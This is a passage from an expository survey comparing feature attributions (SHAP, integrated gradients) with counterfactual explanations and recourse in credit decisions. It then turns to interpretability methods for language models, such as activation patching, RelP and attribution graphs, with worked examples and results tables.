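Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, describe how curvature causes these errors. For a smooth model, they show that any attribution method satisfying completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom has the form

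attribution = slope × (value − baseline value) + remainder

The remainder is 0 for a linear model. Otherwise, under mild conditions, its size is at most proportional to the model's greatest curvature times the number of features. Under the rule 30x − 10x², the slope at two years is −10, so the first term is −10 × 2 = −20. The attribution is 20, so the remainder is 40, twice the size of the first term, which is the one the reader wants.

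This result is the best argument for using attributions as forecasts. If a lender knows that its model is nearly linear between the baseline and the applicant, it can get a good estimate of the slope for a feature by dividing the feature's attribution by its difference from the baseline. But the lender can't tell from the attributions alone whether the model is nearly linear.

Knowing that features do not interact is not enough to predict what happens when one of them changes. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* considers models that add up a separate function of each feature, which is the most favourable case for SHAP. Each SHAP value is then the function's value for this applicant minus its average. But if those functions are decision trees of unlimited depth, a function's value at two years places no limit on its value at three. Explanations for more applicants do not help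 either, because a sufficiently complicated model can match any finite number of them and still behave arbitrarily elsewhere.

By the paper's strict standard, an explanation is informative only if it rules out some behaviour with certainty. A user who considers wildly irregular models unlikely could still learn something from an explanation that fails this standard, but would also be relying on knowledge about the model. The paper recommends that lenders supply such knowledge, for example by reporting how fast the score can change.

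### Gradients and direct queries

A gradient measures the slope directly, so it seems better suited to questions about small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the gradient can correctly detect whether a model is sensitive to a feature, provided the change is small enough. How small depends on the model, and the gradient does not reveal this. For example, a model's output could be flat at two years in the job and rise steeply from two years and one month. Knowing how small the change must be requires a limit on how fast the slope can change. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* proves that a limit on how steep the slope can be is not enough.

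Bilodeau and colleagues recommend instead defining the question precisely and then running the model on changed inputs. To find out how another year in the job would change the score, we can enter three years instead of two and read off the result. If the question covers a range of values, we need more queries and some limit on how fast the score can change, since otherwise the score could jump between the values we tried.

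They work out how many queries are needed for a model whose output can change by at most 1 for each unit change in the input. Suppose we want to know whether moving a feature by up to 0.05 ever changes the output by at least 0.01. If it does, the output must also change noticeably at nearby values, so random queries are likely to detect the effect. According to their formula, five queries detect such a feature with 92% probability and never flag a feature that has no effect.

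When ten features can all change at once, a 90% chance of detecting a change in the model's output takes roughly 20,000 queries. Each query has a 40% chance of revealing the change with one feature, but only about a 0.01% chance with ten, because 0.4 to the tenth power is about 0.0001. Querying the model is therefore practical for a question about one or two features, but an open-ended search takes many more queries. The same limit on how quickly the output can change does not make complete and linear attributions reliable, because the impossibility proof also applies to models that obey it.

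Another response is to train an attribution method for a specific task. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, rank the internal parts of a language model by how much each helps preserve a chosen behaviour. They argue that the theorem does not apply because their method directly optimises the user's task and learns an ordering that need not satisfy completeness. This is a fair reply, but without completeness, the attributions need not add up to the model's score.

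### What a counterfactual establishes

A counterfactual explanation is correct for the one changed input it describes, because the lender's program has run the model on that input. If an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan, that remains true as long as the lender uses the same model.

Even so, £46,000 might not be enough. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* compares two models that share a counterfactual. A shallow decision tree gives the new decision over a wide area around the changed input, while a random forest (a model that combines many trees) returns to the original decision after a very small further change. An ordinary counterfactual therefore has the same weakness as an attribution.

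One way to make a counterfactual explanation more informative is to report the changed input's score and a limit on how fast the score can change. Suppose the lender's threshold is a 10% risk of default, the counterfactual has a risk of 8%, and the risk never changes by more than one percentage point per £1,000 of income. Any income within £2,000 of the one in the counterfactual would also be accepted.

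The other is to guarantee that the counterfactual is the nearest one. Every input closer to the applicant's must then get the original decision. If £45,000 is the nearest sufficient income, the applicant knows that £44,000 would not have been enough on its own. The paper notes that practical methods use approximate searches without this guarantee. For some models, however, logical solvers can guarantee how close a counterfactual is to the nearest one.

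Irregular models are a practical problem because people can't always make exactly the recommended change. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes a model that favours people with two to four years in their current job but not those with five or more. An applicant advised to stay longer could stay too long. Someone who makes only part of a recommended change could also end up worse off. Lenders can prevent both problems by requiring the model to be monotonic, meaning that a change in the recommended direction never hurts the applicant.

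### When changing one feature changes another

The counterfactual correctly describes the model, but an applicant acts in the world, where features affect one another. This matters for recourse, a change that a person can make to obtain a better decision. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, illustrate the difference with an applicant who has a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000. The lender requires

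salary + 5 × balance ≥ $225,000

The applicant's total is $200,000. A counterfactual search that changes one feature at a time finds that either a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000 would be enough. But suppose people in the applicant's position save 30% of their salary. Each extra dollar of salary then adds $1 directly and $1.50 through the balance, so a raise of $10,000 is enough, rather than the $25,000 the search found.

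To calculate the effect of an action, Karimi and colleagues use a causal model, a set of equations that describe how each feature depends on others. The calculation has three steps:

1. Find the part of each feature that the equations do not explain. The applicant's salary accounts for $22,500 of the balance, which leaves $2,500.
2. Set the features that the applicant acts on to their new values, here a salary of $85,000.
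3. Recalculate everything that depends on them. The new balance is $25,500 + $2,500 = $28,000, and the total reaches $225,000.

The search for recourse then looks for the cheapest set of actions that reverses the decision once all their consequences have followed:

min over A: cost(A), subject to: decision(x after A) ≠ decision(x)

The answer can be a counterfactual other than the nearest one. A salary of $85,000 with a balance of $28,000 changes two features, but the applicant has to act on only one of them. Raising the balance to $30,000 instead takes about twice as much effort by the paper's measure.

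A counterfactual can also fail when changing one feature changes another. Barocas and colleagues describe an applicant who is told to increase their income and finds a better-paid job. The new job resets their length of employment, which the model also uses, so the lender may refuse them again. The explanation was correct if everything else stayed the same, but it left out the condition that length of employment could not change. Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, making the changes in a counterfactual produces exactly the input it describes only if none of the changed features affects any other feature.

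They tested the difference on German credit data. One rejected applicant was a 32-year-old man who wanted to borrow $1,938 over 24 months. The nearest counterfactual was the same man at 38, so he would have had to wait six years. Under the causal model, he could instead wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the loan to 22 months. Across 50 rejected applicants, actions based on counterfactuals required more effort on average than those based on the causal model, by 39% for a logistic regression and 65% for a decision tree.

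These percentages depend on the causal model being correct. Karimi and colleagues chose which features influence which, then fitted the equations to the data by linear regression. They also prove that, if the causal model is correct, the actions their method recommends never require more effort than those a counterfactual suggests, so the experiment measures only the size of the advantage. If the lender's causal model is wrong, an applicant could take the easier action and still be refused.

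*Decomposing Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decision Making* (Pawelczyk, Tiyavorabun and Kasneci, 2022) tries to account for dependence between features without assuming a full causal model. Its method learns from data how other features vary with the ones a borrower might change, and includes those shifts when it estimates the result. This requires less prior knowledge than a full causal model, but a pattern across many borrowers may not hold when one borrower changes something. For example, people with high salaries may have large savings partly because they are older, so a raise may increase a borrower's savings by less than the pattern implies.

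The causal view also separates whether a feature can change from whether a person can change it directly. An applicant cannot directly set their credit score, but the score may improve if they pay off a debt. Karimi and colleagues therefore distinguish three kinds of features: those that cannot change, such as race; those that change only as a consequence of something else, such as a credit score; and those that a person can act on, such as a bank balance. A search that holds the credit score fixed would miss some of the applicant's best options.

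Wachter and colleagues saw it as an advantage that counterfactual explanations require no causal knowledge. This is true for explaining the model's decision, but using the explanation as a plan does require causal knowledge. A lender that presents a counterfactual as advice implicitly claims to have that knowledge.

### What the distance measure hides

To judge which of two counterfactuals is nearer, a lender must decide how much change in one feature equals a given change in another. Barocas and colleagues point out that methods usually base this on the spread of values in the training data. So a year in the job might count the same as $5,000 of annual income at one lender and $10,000 at a competitor.

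Suppose two lenders have the same rule for accepting people, and an applicant would be accepted with either $7,500 more income or one more year in the job. The first lender treats the extra income as equivalent to one and a half years in the job, so it recommends waiting a year, the smaller change. The second treats it as equivalent to nine months, so it recommends earning more. Neither exchange rate is based on how hard the changes are for this applicant.

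The difficulty of a change also varies from person to person. One applicant may be able to move to a better-paid job immediately, while another may need six months to earn a raise. By then, staying in the same job might have been enough. In a pilot study for *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), the usual measures of a good counterfactual did not match people's preferences. The paper proposes a model in which each person has their own difficulty rating for every feature and a limit beyond which they would reject a change.

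A search for easy changes can also mislead the applicant about why the lender refused. Barocas and colleagues warn that a decision might depend largely on a characteristic such as race, while the counterfactual mentions only a small change in income because that is easier to make. The applicant would then believe that the outcome was within their control. Someone who wants to challenge the decision may need the lender to disclose the features that are hardest to change.

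Most counterfactual methods treat the outcome as a yes or no, although a lender usually sets an interest rate as well. An applicant who learns that a higher income would secure a loan may not realise that the loan would be expensive. Qualifying for a cheaper loan might require paying off debt instead. The lender chooses which outcome the counterfactual aims for, and could choose the most profitable one.

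Lenders could tailor their advice by asking applicants about their health, family and plans, but Barocas and colleagues object that this would invade people's privacy in order to protect their choices. Lenders could instead offer several different counterfactuals and let applicants pick, as Wachter and colleagues suggested, or let applicants try out changes themselves. Both options make better use of what applicants know about their own lives, but each additional answer reveals more of the model, so a lender that wants to keep its model secret has a reason to limit how many it gives.

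## Can the two kinds of explanation be combined?

An attribution may compare a refused applicant with a very different baseline, while a counterfactual explanation doesn't show how much each of its changes matters. Some researchers try to solve both problems by using counterfactuals as the baseline for SHAP. Others start with a counterfactual and divide the credit for the new decision among the features that were changed.

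### Accepted applicants as the baseline

In the loan example, the attributions of 6, 6 and 10 come from a comparison with the spotless applicant. The lender would also accept someone whose only problem is a short credit history, and that person is the nearest counterfactual, two changes away. If that person replaces the spotless applicant as the baseline, the attributions become 11 for high debt, 11 for missed payments and 0 for the short credit history. The features with nonzero attributions are then the same two that appear in the counterfactual explanation.

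Albini, Long and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, turned this idea into a general method called Counterfactual SHAP. For each refused applicant, it has three steps:

1. Find a set of counterfactuals. The main experiments use the 100 most similar people in the training data whom the model would accept.
2. Compute SHAP values with this set as the baseline, filling in missing features by the interventional average.
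3. For each feature, compare the applicant's value with the average in the set, and report whether the applicant should raise or lower it.

The last step is there because the sign of an attribution does not show which way to move a feature. But an average can hide differences among the accepted people. If half of them have spent less time in their job than the applicant and half have spent more, these differences may cancel out, and the average would then indicate no change.

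The attributions add up to the applicant's score minus the average score of the counterfactuals. If the counterfactuals are close to the threshold, this total is roughly how far the applicant is from being accepted. Linearity holds for a fixed baseline but not for the whole procedure, because a different model has different counterfactuals. The impossibility theorem for complete and linear methods therefore does not directly apply. This doesn't make the attributions good forecasts, because with one feature and one counterfactual, the attribution is only the difference between two scores.

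### How well do the attributions guide a change?

Albini and colleagues measure this with a score called counterfactual-ability. They simulate an applicant who changes only the k features that count most against them, in the recommended directions, until the model accepts. They then measure how far the applicant has moved through the population. For example, going from the median income to the 70th percentile is a move of 0.2. Explanations that lead to smaller moves have higher counterfactual-ability. In the main results, the applicant divides their effort among the k features at random.

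The tests used tree ensembles trained on two credit datasets, HELOC (home equity credit lines) and Lending Club, and on a dataset of wine ratings. The strongest alternative was SHAP with a baseline drawn from everyone the model would accept, however different from the applicant. The table shows the percentage of cases in which Counterfactual SHAP led to a smaller change, minus the percentage in which it led to a larger one.

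| Dataset | Neighbours in the baseline | One feature may change | Three may change | Five may change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 100 | −1.0 | 6.3 | 6.4 |
| HELOC | 1 | −8.6 | −18.1 | −31.7 |
| Lending Club | 100 | −7.8 | 5.0 | 17.1 |
| Lending Club | 1 | −28.0 | −5.0 | 8.0 |
| Wine | 100 | 7.9 | 15.2 | 9.7 |
| Wine | 1 | −0.4 | 8.2 | 8.5 |

With 100 neighbours, the method usually helps when the applicant can change several features. When only one can change, it loses on both credit datasets, although according to the paper's summary it beats the alternatives on all three datasets. A single neighbour is a poor baseline for credit, probably because the attributions then depend on one person's peculiarities. Using too many neighbours can also hurt. With 1,000, the wine result for five features falls to −37.0.

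The comparison also varies both the attributions and the directions at once. Counterfactual SHAP takes its directions from people near each applicant, while the other methods use one direction per feature for everybody, based on the feature's overall correlation with the outcome. Some of Counterfactual SHAP's advantage may come from better directions rather than better attributions. A fairer test would give every method the same directions.

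### When counting changes gives the same answer as SHAP

Counting how often counterfactuals change each feature, as Mothilal and Tan did with DiCE, also turns counterfactuals into importance scores. Albini, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations*, prove that the count and Counterfactual SHAP can be made to agree. This takes a change to each method and a condition on the counterfactuals:

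- SHAP explains the decision, with 1 for a refusal and 0 for an acceptance, instead of the score.
- The count gives each feature in a counterfactual a credit of 1/c instead of 1, where c is the number of features changed. The credits then add up to 1.
- Every counterfactual is maximally sparse, meaning that undoing any of its changes, alone or together, brings back the refusal.

They agree because, in a maximally sparse counterfactual, restoring the applicant's own value for any one of the changed features brings back the refusal. If we restore the values one at a time, the first therefore brings back the refusal and the others add nothing. Each of the c changed features comes first in 1/c of the orders, so SHAP also gives each one 1/c.

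Maximal sparsity is sufficient but not necessary. The paper gives an exact condition for a single counterfactual, but that condition amounts to requiring that SHAP give all the changed features the same value. The result extends to other rules from voting theory that divide the credit equally here. The paper includes the Banzhaf value among them, but that value must first be rescaled, since it gives three such features 1/4 each.

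The two methods can differ a lot when a counterfactual includes unneeded changes. Suppose a lender's model approves people who have a steady job and either a guarantor or both savings and a clean payment record. An applicant has none of these. The counterfactual has all four, plus a different address, which the model ignores.

| Change | Normalised count | SHAP for the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Steady job | 1/5 | 7/12 |
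| Guarantor | 1/5 | 3/12 |
| Savings | 1/5 | 1/12 |
| Clean payment record | 1/5 | 1/12 |
| New address | 1/5 | 0 |

SHAP gives the most credit to the job, which the applicant cannot do without, and none to the address. The count treats all five changes alike. (This is the paper's own example in lending terms. The paper prints the original and changed inputs the wrong way round, so its remarks about which features are necessary don't fit the printed version.)

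Albini and colleagues then measured how much each alteration changes the feature rankings. They explained 1,000 predictions from each of three datasets (HELOC, Lending Club and Adult-Income), again with 100 neighbours as counterfactuals, and calculated the rank correlation between the rankings before and after each alteration. A correlation of 1 means the ranking stayed the same.

| Alteration | Rank correlation |
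|---|---|
| Normalising the count | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| Explaining the decision instead of the score, with ordinary counterfactuals | 0.89 |
| Explaining the decision instead of the score, with maximally sparse counterfactuals | 0.94 to 0.97 |
| Making the counterfactuals maximally sparse, for SHAP | 0.43 to 0.84 |
| Making the counterfactuals maximally sparse, for the count | 0.03 to 0.77 |

Sparsity matters far more than the other two. A neighbour in the training data is a real person, who probably differs from the applicant in many ways irrelevant to the decision, and the count includes all of them. The counts before and after removing unneeded changes are almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.03. Anyone who uses such counts should therefore remove those changes first. However, the resulting record may no longer resemble a real person, which matters if the applicant is supposed to act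 on it.

### Trimming a counterfactual with Shapley values

*Joint Distribution-Informed Shapley Values for Sparse Counterfactual Explanations* (You, Bian and Cao, 2024) uses attributions to trim counterfactuals to fewer changes. Its method, COLA, takes a group of refused people and a set of counterfactuals from any search program. It matches people with counterfactuals to minimise the total distance between them, a calculation known as optimal transport. It then computes Shapley values with the matched counterfactuals as the baseline. Finally, it copies a limited number of the counterfactual values into each person's record, choosing features at random but favouring those with large positive or negative attributions.

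Across four datasets, COLA achieved the full effect of the original counterfactuals with 26% to 45% of their changes. On German credit data, this took an average of 3.1 changes per person. To check whether the baseline matters, You and colleagues kept the matching but computed the Shapley values against the training data, as ordinary SHAP does. On German credit data, this version needed 5.3 changes to reach 80% of the effect, while COLA needed 1.7. It did not reach the full effect on any dataset. You and colleagues measure the effect over the whole group, so an 80% effect can still leave some people refused.

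The loan rule shows how this kind of trimming can go wrong. Suppose a counterfactual removes all three problems and we want to keep only two of the changes. If we use the attributions of the score (6, 6 and 10), COLA usually keeps the change to the credit history, which the applicant doesn't need. It picks the right pair only about 20% of the time. If we use the attributions of the decision (0.5, 0.5 and 0), it always picks the right pair.

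For a single applicant, we can also test the changes directly. When we put back the short credit history, the lender still accepts, so we drop that change. Putting back either the debt or the missed payments leads to a refusal, so we keep those two changes. This takes three runs of the model and no attributions. With many features and complicated interactions, we might also have to test combinations of changes, and a good ranking could then save time. On German credit data, where the best trimming could be calculated, a version of COLA came close to it for counterfactuals from DiCE but not for those based on nearest neighbours.

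### Dividing an interaction along the path

After trimming, every remaining change may be needed, but we may still want to know how much each contributed. This is difficult when the changes work only in combination. In the earlier example, x1·x2², suppose both features rise from 0 to 1. Neither change has an effect by itself, so Shapley's rule splits the 1-point increase equally between them.

Belahcen and Mussard (2026), in *Aumann-SHAP*, break each change into small steps and apply Shapley's rule to the steps. With two half-steps per feature, there are six possible orders:

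| Order in which the features take a half-step | Feature 1 adds | Feature 2 adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2, 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 1, 2 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| 1, 2, 2, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2, 1, 1, 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 2, 1, 2, 1 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 2, 2, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.417 | 0.583 |

In the second row, for example, both features are at 0.5 after two half-steps, so the term equals 0.5 × 0.5² = 0.125. The latest step changed feature 2, so feature 2 gets the 0.125.

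With ten steps per feature, the shares are 0.35 and 0.65. As the steps get smaller, the shares approach the integrated gradients values of 1/3 and 2/3, a connection Sundararajan and Najmi had already described. Aumann-SHAP adds a way to divide each interaction separately. It can do this for tree ensembles too, because it needs only the model's scores at the grid points.

The paper treats 1/3 and 2/3 as the ground truth and calls the equal split biased. But 1/3 and 2/3 are the correct shares only if we already prefer integrated gradients to Shapley values, and the axioms do not determine which method to prefer. An applicant who gains nothing from either change alone could reasonably consider the two changes equally important.

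On German credit data, switching from the equal split to Aumann-SHAP changed the order of the features in 17 of 138 cases (12.3%). In one case, changes to the applicant's checking account and credit history had a joint effect of 0.132 on the score. The equal split gives each feature 0.066, while Aumann-SHAP gives 0.114 to the checking account and 0.018 to the credit history. From the paper's description, both appear to be yes-or-no features. Under the paper's rule for categories, a half-step is an even mixture of the two real cases, so two such features would always share their interaction equally. The unequal shares therefore seem to depend on the model's scores for values between yes and no, which no real applicant could have.

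Belahcen and Mussard also tested which order of changes works fastest. They turned an image of a handwritten 1 into a 7 by replacing pixels, starting with those with the largest attributions. Aumann-SHAP needed 4 pixels to bring the probability of a 7 to 50%, the equal split needed 5, and sorting by the size of the change in each pixel needed 14. To reach 90%, Aumann-SHAP and the equal split both needed 6. Attributions were therefore useful for choosing which pixels to change, but how the method divided the interactions made little difference on this one pair of images.

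### FLEX and GradCFA

*FLEX* (Keshtmand, Nzoyem and Clark, 2025) ranks features by how often DiCE's counterfactuals change them, for one case, a group of similar cases or a whole dataset. Users can choose to ignore small changes. Across whole datasets, the rankings resembled SHAP's, with a rank correlation of roughly 0.75 for both traffic accident severity and loan approval. Both methods ranked the credit score first for loans.

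Because FLEX counts how often each feature changes, it can rate a feature as important even when the changes weren't needed. In one group of severe accidents, all the drivers had more than ten years' experience, and 42% of the counterfactuals for a minor accident changed the driver's experience. Keshtmand and colleagues suggest that experienced drivers may be overconfident. DiCE may instead have changed the feature unnecessarily, and the count doesn't show which explanation is right.

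GradCFA (Sanderson, Mao and Woo, 2025), a method designed for neural networks, produces attributions while it searches for counterfactuals. It averages each feature's gradient over the steps of the search and reports the size of the average. These numbers do not add up to the score. A feature can get a low value if its gradient is positive in one part of the search and negative in another. The search starts from random values, so some of the gradients may come from inputs quite unlike the applicant's.

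In examples from three datasets (credit approval, obesity and fetal health), GradCFA and SHAP agreed on the most important feature but differed on the less important ones. Sanderson and colleagues also repeated the search with one feature held fixed. For credit approval, holding prior default fixed lowered the average probability of the desired decision to 0.37, and the search failed. Debt had the lowest attribution, and holding it fixed left the probability at 0.77, almost the same as with every feature free. This test is much like Mothilal and Tan's test of sufficiency, which top-ranked features mostly failed. Here the result favours the top-ranked feature, but SHAP ranked the same feature first, so the result supports GradCFA and SHAP equally.

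### One list can still fit different rules

Ordinary SHAP gives a refused applicant with high debt and missed payments the same attributions whether the lender refuses people with either problem (the "or" rule) or only people with both (the "and" rule). Using counterfactuals as the baseline does not fix this. Under the "or" rule, the nearest counterfactual removes both problems, and each feature gets 0.5. Under the "and" rule, there are two nearest counterfactuals, one without the high debt and one without the missed payments. With each as the baseline, the feature that changes gets 1 and the other gets 0, so each feature again averages 0.5, and the applicant still can't tell whether one change is enough.

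The plain count of changes does distinguish these two rules. It gives 1 and 1 under the "or" rule, and 0.5 and 0.5 under the "and" rule, because its total is the average number of changes in a counterfactual. Normalising the count, which is necessary to match SHAP, removes this information.

The attributions also depend on which counterfactuals the program finds or the lender selects. In the original loan example, the attributions of the score are 11, 11 and 0 with the nearest accepted applicant as the baseline, but 8.5, 8.5 and 5 if we average over both accepted applicants. If a lender leaves out every counterfactual that changes the applicant's sex, sex gets an attribution of 0, even if changing it alone would have reversed the refusal. The attributions would still add up correctly, so a check of completeness would not reveal the omission. Publishing the counterfactuals with the attributions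 would let an auditor see that none changes the applicant's sex, and let the applicant see whether one change is enough.

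## Does the same contrast arise inside language models?

A language model scores every possible next word, and we can explain such a score in the same two ways. The features can be parts of the prompt, such as words or sentences. Researchers also use the model's internal components as features, such as individual neurons or the attention heads that move information between word positions.

To measure a feature's effect by removing it, we have to decide what it means for the feature to be missing. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the example "Her acting never fails to impress". If we delete "never", the sentence is still fluent but means the opposite. If we delete "fails", we get "Her acting never to impress", and the model's score for that may be unreliable because the sentence is unlike the text it was trained on. Many methods instead replace the word with a mask token, a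 placeholder for a hidden word, but some models were trained without one. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore calls an attribution faithful only if it predicts the effects of changes that the model's training covered.

### Attribution over long prompts

Suppose the example sentence scores +1 for positive sentiment. Masking either "never" or "fails" lowers the score to −1, and masking both brings it back to +1. If we start with both words masked, restoring the first lowers the score by 2 and restoring the second raises it by 2, whichever order we use. Each word's changes average to 0 across the two orders, so both Shapley values are 0, although the score depends entirely on these two words. A single number for the pair describes their effect better, because the score depends only on whether exactly one of them is masked.

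SPEX looks for numbers like this. It writes the score under any masking pattern m as

f(m) = Σ F(k) · (−1)^(number of words in k that m masks)

where the sum runs over all sets k of words. A prompt with n words has 2^n such sets, but Kang and colleagues found that almost all the values F(k) are close to zero. SPEX chooses masks that sort the sets into a few hundred groups and measures the total for each group. If a group has only one large F(k), the total roughly equals it. SPEX then changes which words it masks. The total switches sign whenever the change affects an odd number of words in k, so a series of changes reveals which words k contains. The method borrows this step from error-correcting codes.

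A prompt with 100 features takes about 20,000 runs of the model, and by the paper's formula, 1,000 features take only about 50% more. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut the number of runs by a factor of about ten. They noticed that important sets usually contain smaller important sets. When they dropped one word from an important set, the remaining set was also important more than 80% of the time. Boosted decision trees learn such patterns well, so ProxySPEX fits them to the model's scores for randomly masked prompts and reads the values F(k) off the trees, where about 200 values are enough.

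Both papers measure faithfulness by how well an explanation predicts the score when words are masked at random. They report this as R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for an explanation that always predicts the average. On four datasets, with inputs of up to 512 words, ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than a sparse additive regression, while SHAP had an R² below 0. This test puts SHAP at a disadvantage because random masks nearly always hide about half the words, whereas a Shapley value gives equal weight to every possible number of unmasked words. SHAP's low R² means that its values predict the score poorly when about half the prompt is masked, but few users would want to predict the score in that case.

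Kang and colleagues also tried SPEX on a mistake by GPT-4o mini. In their version of the trolley problem, the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. When asked whether the statement "You should not pull the lever" was true or false, the model answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the most negative attributions to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. The direct test would be to reword the puzzle without those words and see whether the answer changes.

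### Activation patching and attribution patching

A common prompt for testing a model's internal components is "After John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a book to", which the model should continue with "Mary". A second prompt, called the patch prompt, swaps the two names, so the right answer becomes "John". The metric L is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John".

Activation patching runs the model on the original prompt but gives one component the activation it has on the patch prompt:

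effect = L(original prompt, with the patched component) − L(original prompt)

Patching one component is a counterfactual test, and it has the same weakness as changing one feature at a time. If two attention heads can each produce the right answer alone, patching only one of them does not change the answer, just as removing only the high debt does not get the refused applicant accepted.

Testing every component this way takes a separate run for each. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two ordinary runs and one backward pass:

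estimate = (patch activation − original activation) × gradient of L

Saturation can make this estimate wrong. Suppose a component has an activation of 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the patch prompt, and the next step passes on any value up to 1 but caps larger ones at 1. Patching the component lowers the output from 1 to 0, an effect of −1. But the output is flat around an activation of 3, so the gradient and the estimate are both 0.

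| Method | Slope | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | not needed | −1 (the true effect) |
| Attribution patching | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 points | 0.4 | −1.2 |
| Integrated gradients, many points | 1/3 | −1 |
| Relevance propagation | 1/3 | −1 |

The estimate can also be too large. If the activation is 0.5 on the original prompt and 3 on the patch prompt, the gradient is 1 and the estimate is 2.5, but the output rises by only 0.5. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) applied the method to the connections between components and compared the estimates with the effects of real patching. The R² was only 0.27, and the estimates were typically about twice the true effects.

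*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced EAP-IG, which, like integrated gradients, averages the gradient over blends of the two prompts. It uses five points. The table applies the formula from *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) and assumes that the activation changes in proportion to the blend. At activations of 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4, the slopes are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.4.

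Five points are too few when most of the path is flat. If the original activation were 30, the true effect would still be −1, but the estimate would be −6 if the points included the patch end of the path and 0 if they didn't. *EAP-GP* (2025) uses the model's gradients to choose a path meant to avoid flat regions.

In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified two ways attribution patching misses important components. They corrected for both and provided a bound on the probability that important components remain undetected.

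### Relevance propagation in transformers

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the single backward pass but replaces the gradient with the slope from layer-wise relevance propagation (output divided by input), which is 1/3 in the example. The estimate is exact in this example only because the patch activation is 0. If it were 2, patching would have no effect, since both activations are above the cap, but RelP would estimate (2 − 3)/3 = −1/3. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule would correctly give 0 because it compares the outputs at both activations.

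Transformers need two further rules. Their normalisation steps divide activations by a measure of the activations' spread, which RelP treats as a constant. Where a model multiplies two activations, RelP halves the credit to avoid counting the product twice.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues measured the correlation between each method's estimates and the results of activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts like the one about John and Mary. The table gives the correlation for attribution patching first and RelP second. MLP blocks are the layers of neurons between the attention layers, and the residual stream is the running total to which every layer adds its output.

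| Model | MLP outputs | Residual stream | Attention outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195, 0.992 | 0.753, 0.968 | 0.979, 0.962 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006, 0.956 | 0.740, 0.853 | 0.461, 0.965 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.910, 0.952 | 0.391, 0.769 | 0.942, 0.956 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.471, 0.622 | 0.230, 0.549 | 0.395, 0.569 |

RelP's improvement over attribution patching is large where attribution patching did badly, and small or absent where it already worked. Even RelP's correlations were only moderate for Qwen2 7B, the largest of the eight models. The test also used a single task with carefully matched prompts, so it's hard to know how well RelP would do on a large model generating free-form text.

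Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used RelP to find the neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B choose the right verb form, as in "the parents are". They then tested a group of about 200 neurons in the original model. To test whether the group was sufficient, they kept those neurons and set all the others to their average activations, which preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the right form. To test whether it was necessary, they set only those 200 to their averages, which removed nearly all of the preference. RelP found smaller groups than integrated gradients did, with one backward pass instead of ten.

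The size of the group also depends on what counts as a component. The groups were about 100 times smaller when the components were the neurons' own activations instead of the MLP blocks' outputs, which mix those activations together.

### Attribution graphs

Neurons are often hard to interpret because one neuron may respond to many unrelated things. In the Anthropic paper *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore built a replacement model. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a network with up to 30 million units, to reproduce the outputs of a language model's MLP blocks with only a few units active at a time. They call these units features, although they are not inputs to the model. Many respond to something recognisable, such as the word "digital".

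To explain one output, they add correction terms for whatever the transcoder got wrong on that prompt. They also hold the attention patterns and normalisation fixed at the values they had in the original model. The replacement then gives exactly the original output, and each unit's input is a weighted sum of the activations of earlier units. The credit from unit s to unit t is

credit = activation of s × weight from s to t

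An attribution graph shows these credits as arrows from the prompt to the output. For a weighted sum, DeepLIFT and Shapley values with a baseline of zero give the same credits, so choosing between these methods doesn't change the result. The difficult choices are now about how to build the replacement model.

Ameisen and colleagues treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing units' activations in the original model. For the prompt "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku had one path for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the sum. When they reversed the activation of the units for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. When they did the same for the 9, it answered 91. Only the last digit changed, as expected if the two paths are separate. However, 98 ends in the last digit of 9 + 9, and by the same logic the second answer should have been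 92, ending in the last digit of 6 + 6.

In broader checks, they compared the graphs' estimates of how strongly one unit influences another with the effect of switching the first unit off, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. When they made the same change in the replacement model and the original, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the discrepancies grew over later layers. In the case studies, they usually changed groups of units together and chose the layers where this had the largest effect, so these experiments are better evidence about the direction of an effect than about its size.

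Fixing the attention patterns can leave out the most important step. When Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered "(B)" to a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer to a unit for text following "(b)". It did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because attention had selected that option. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention patterns too.

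### Does the replacement work like the original?

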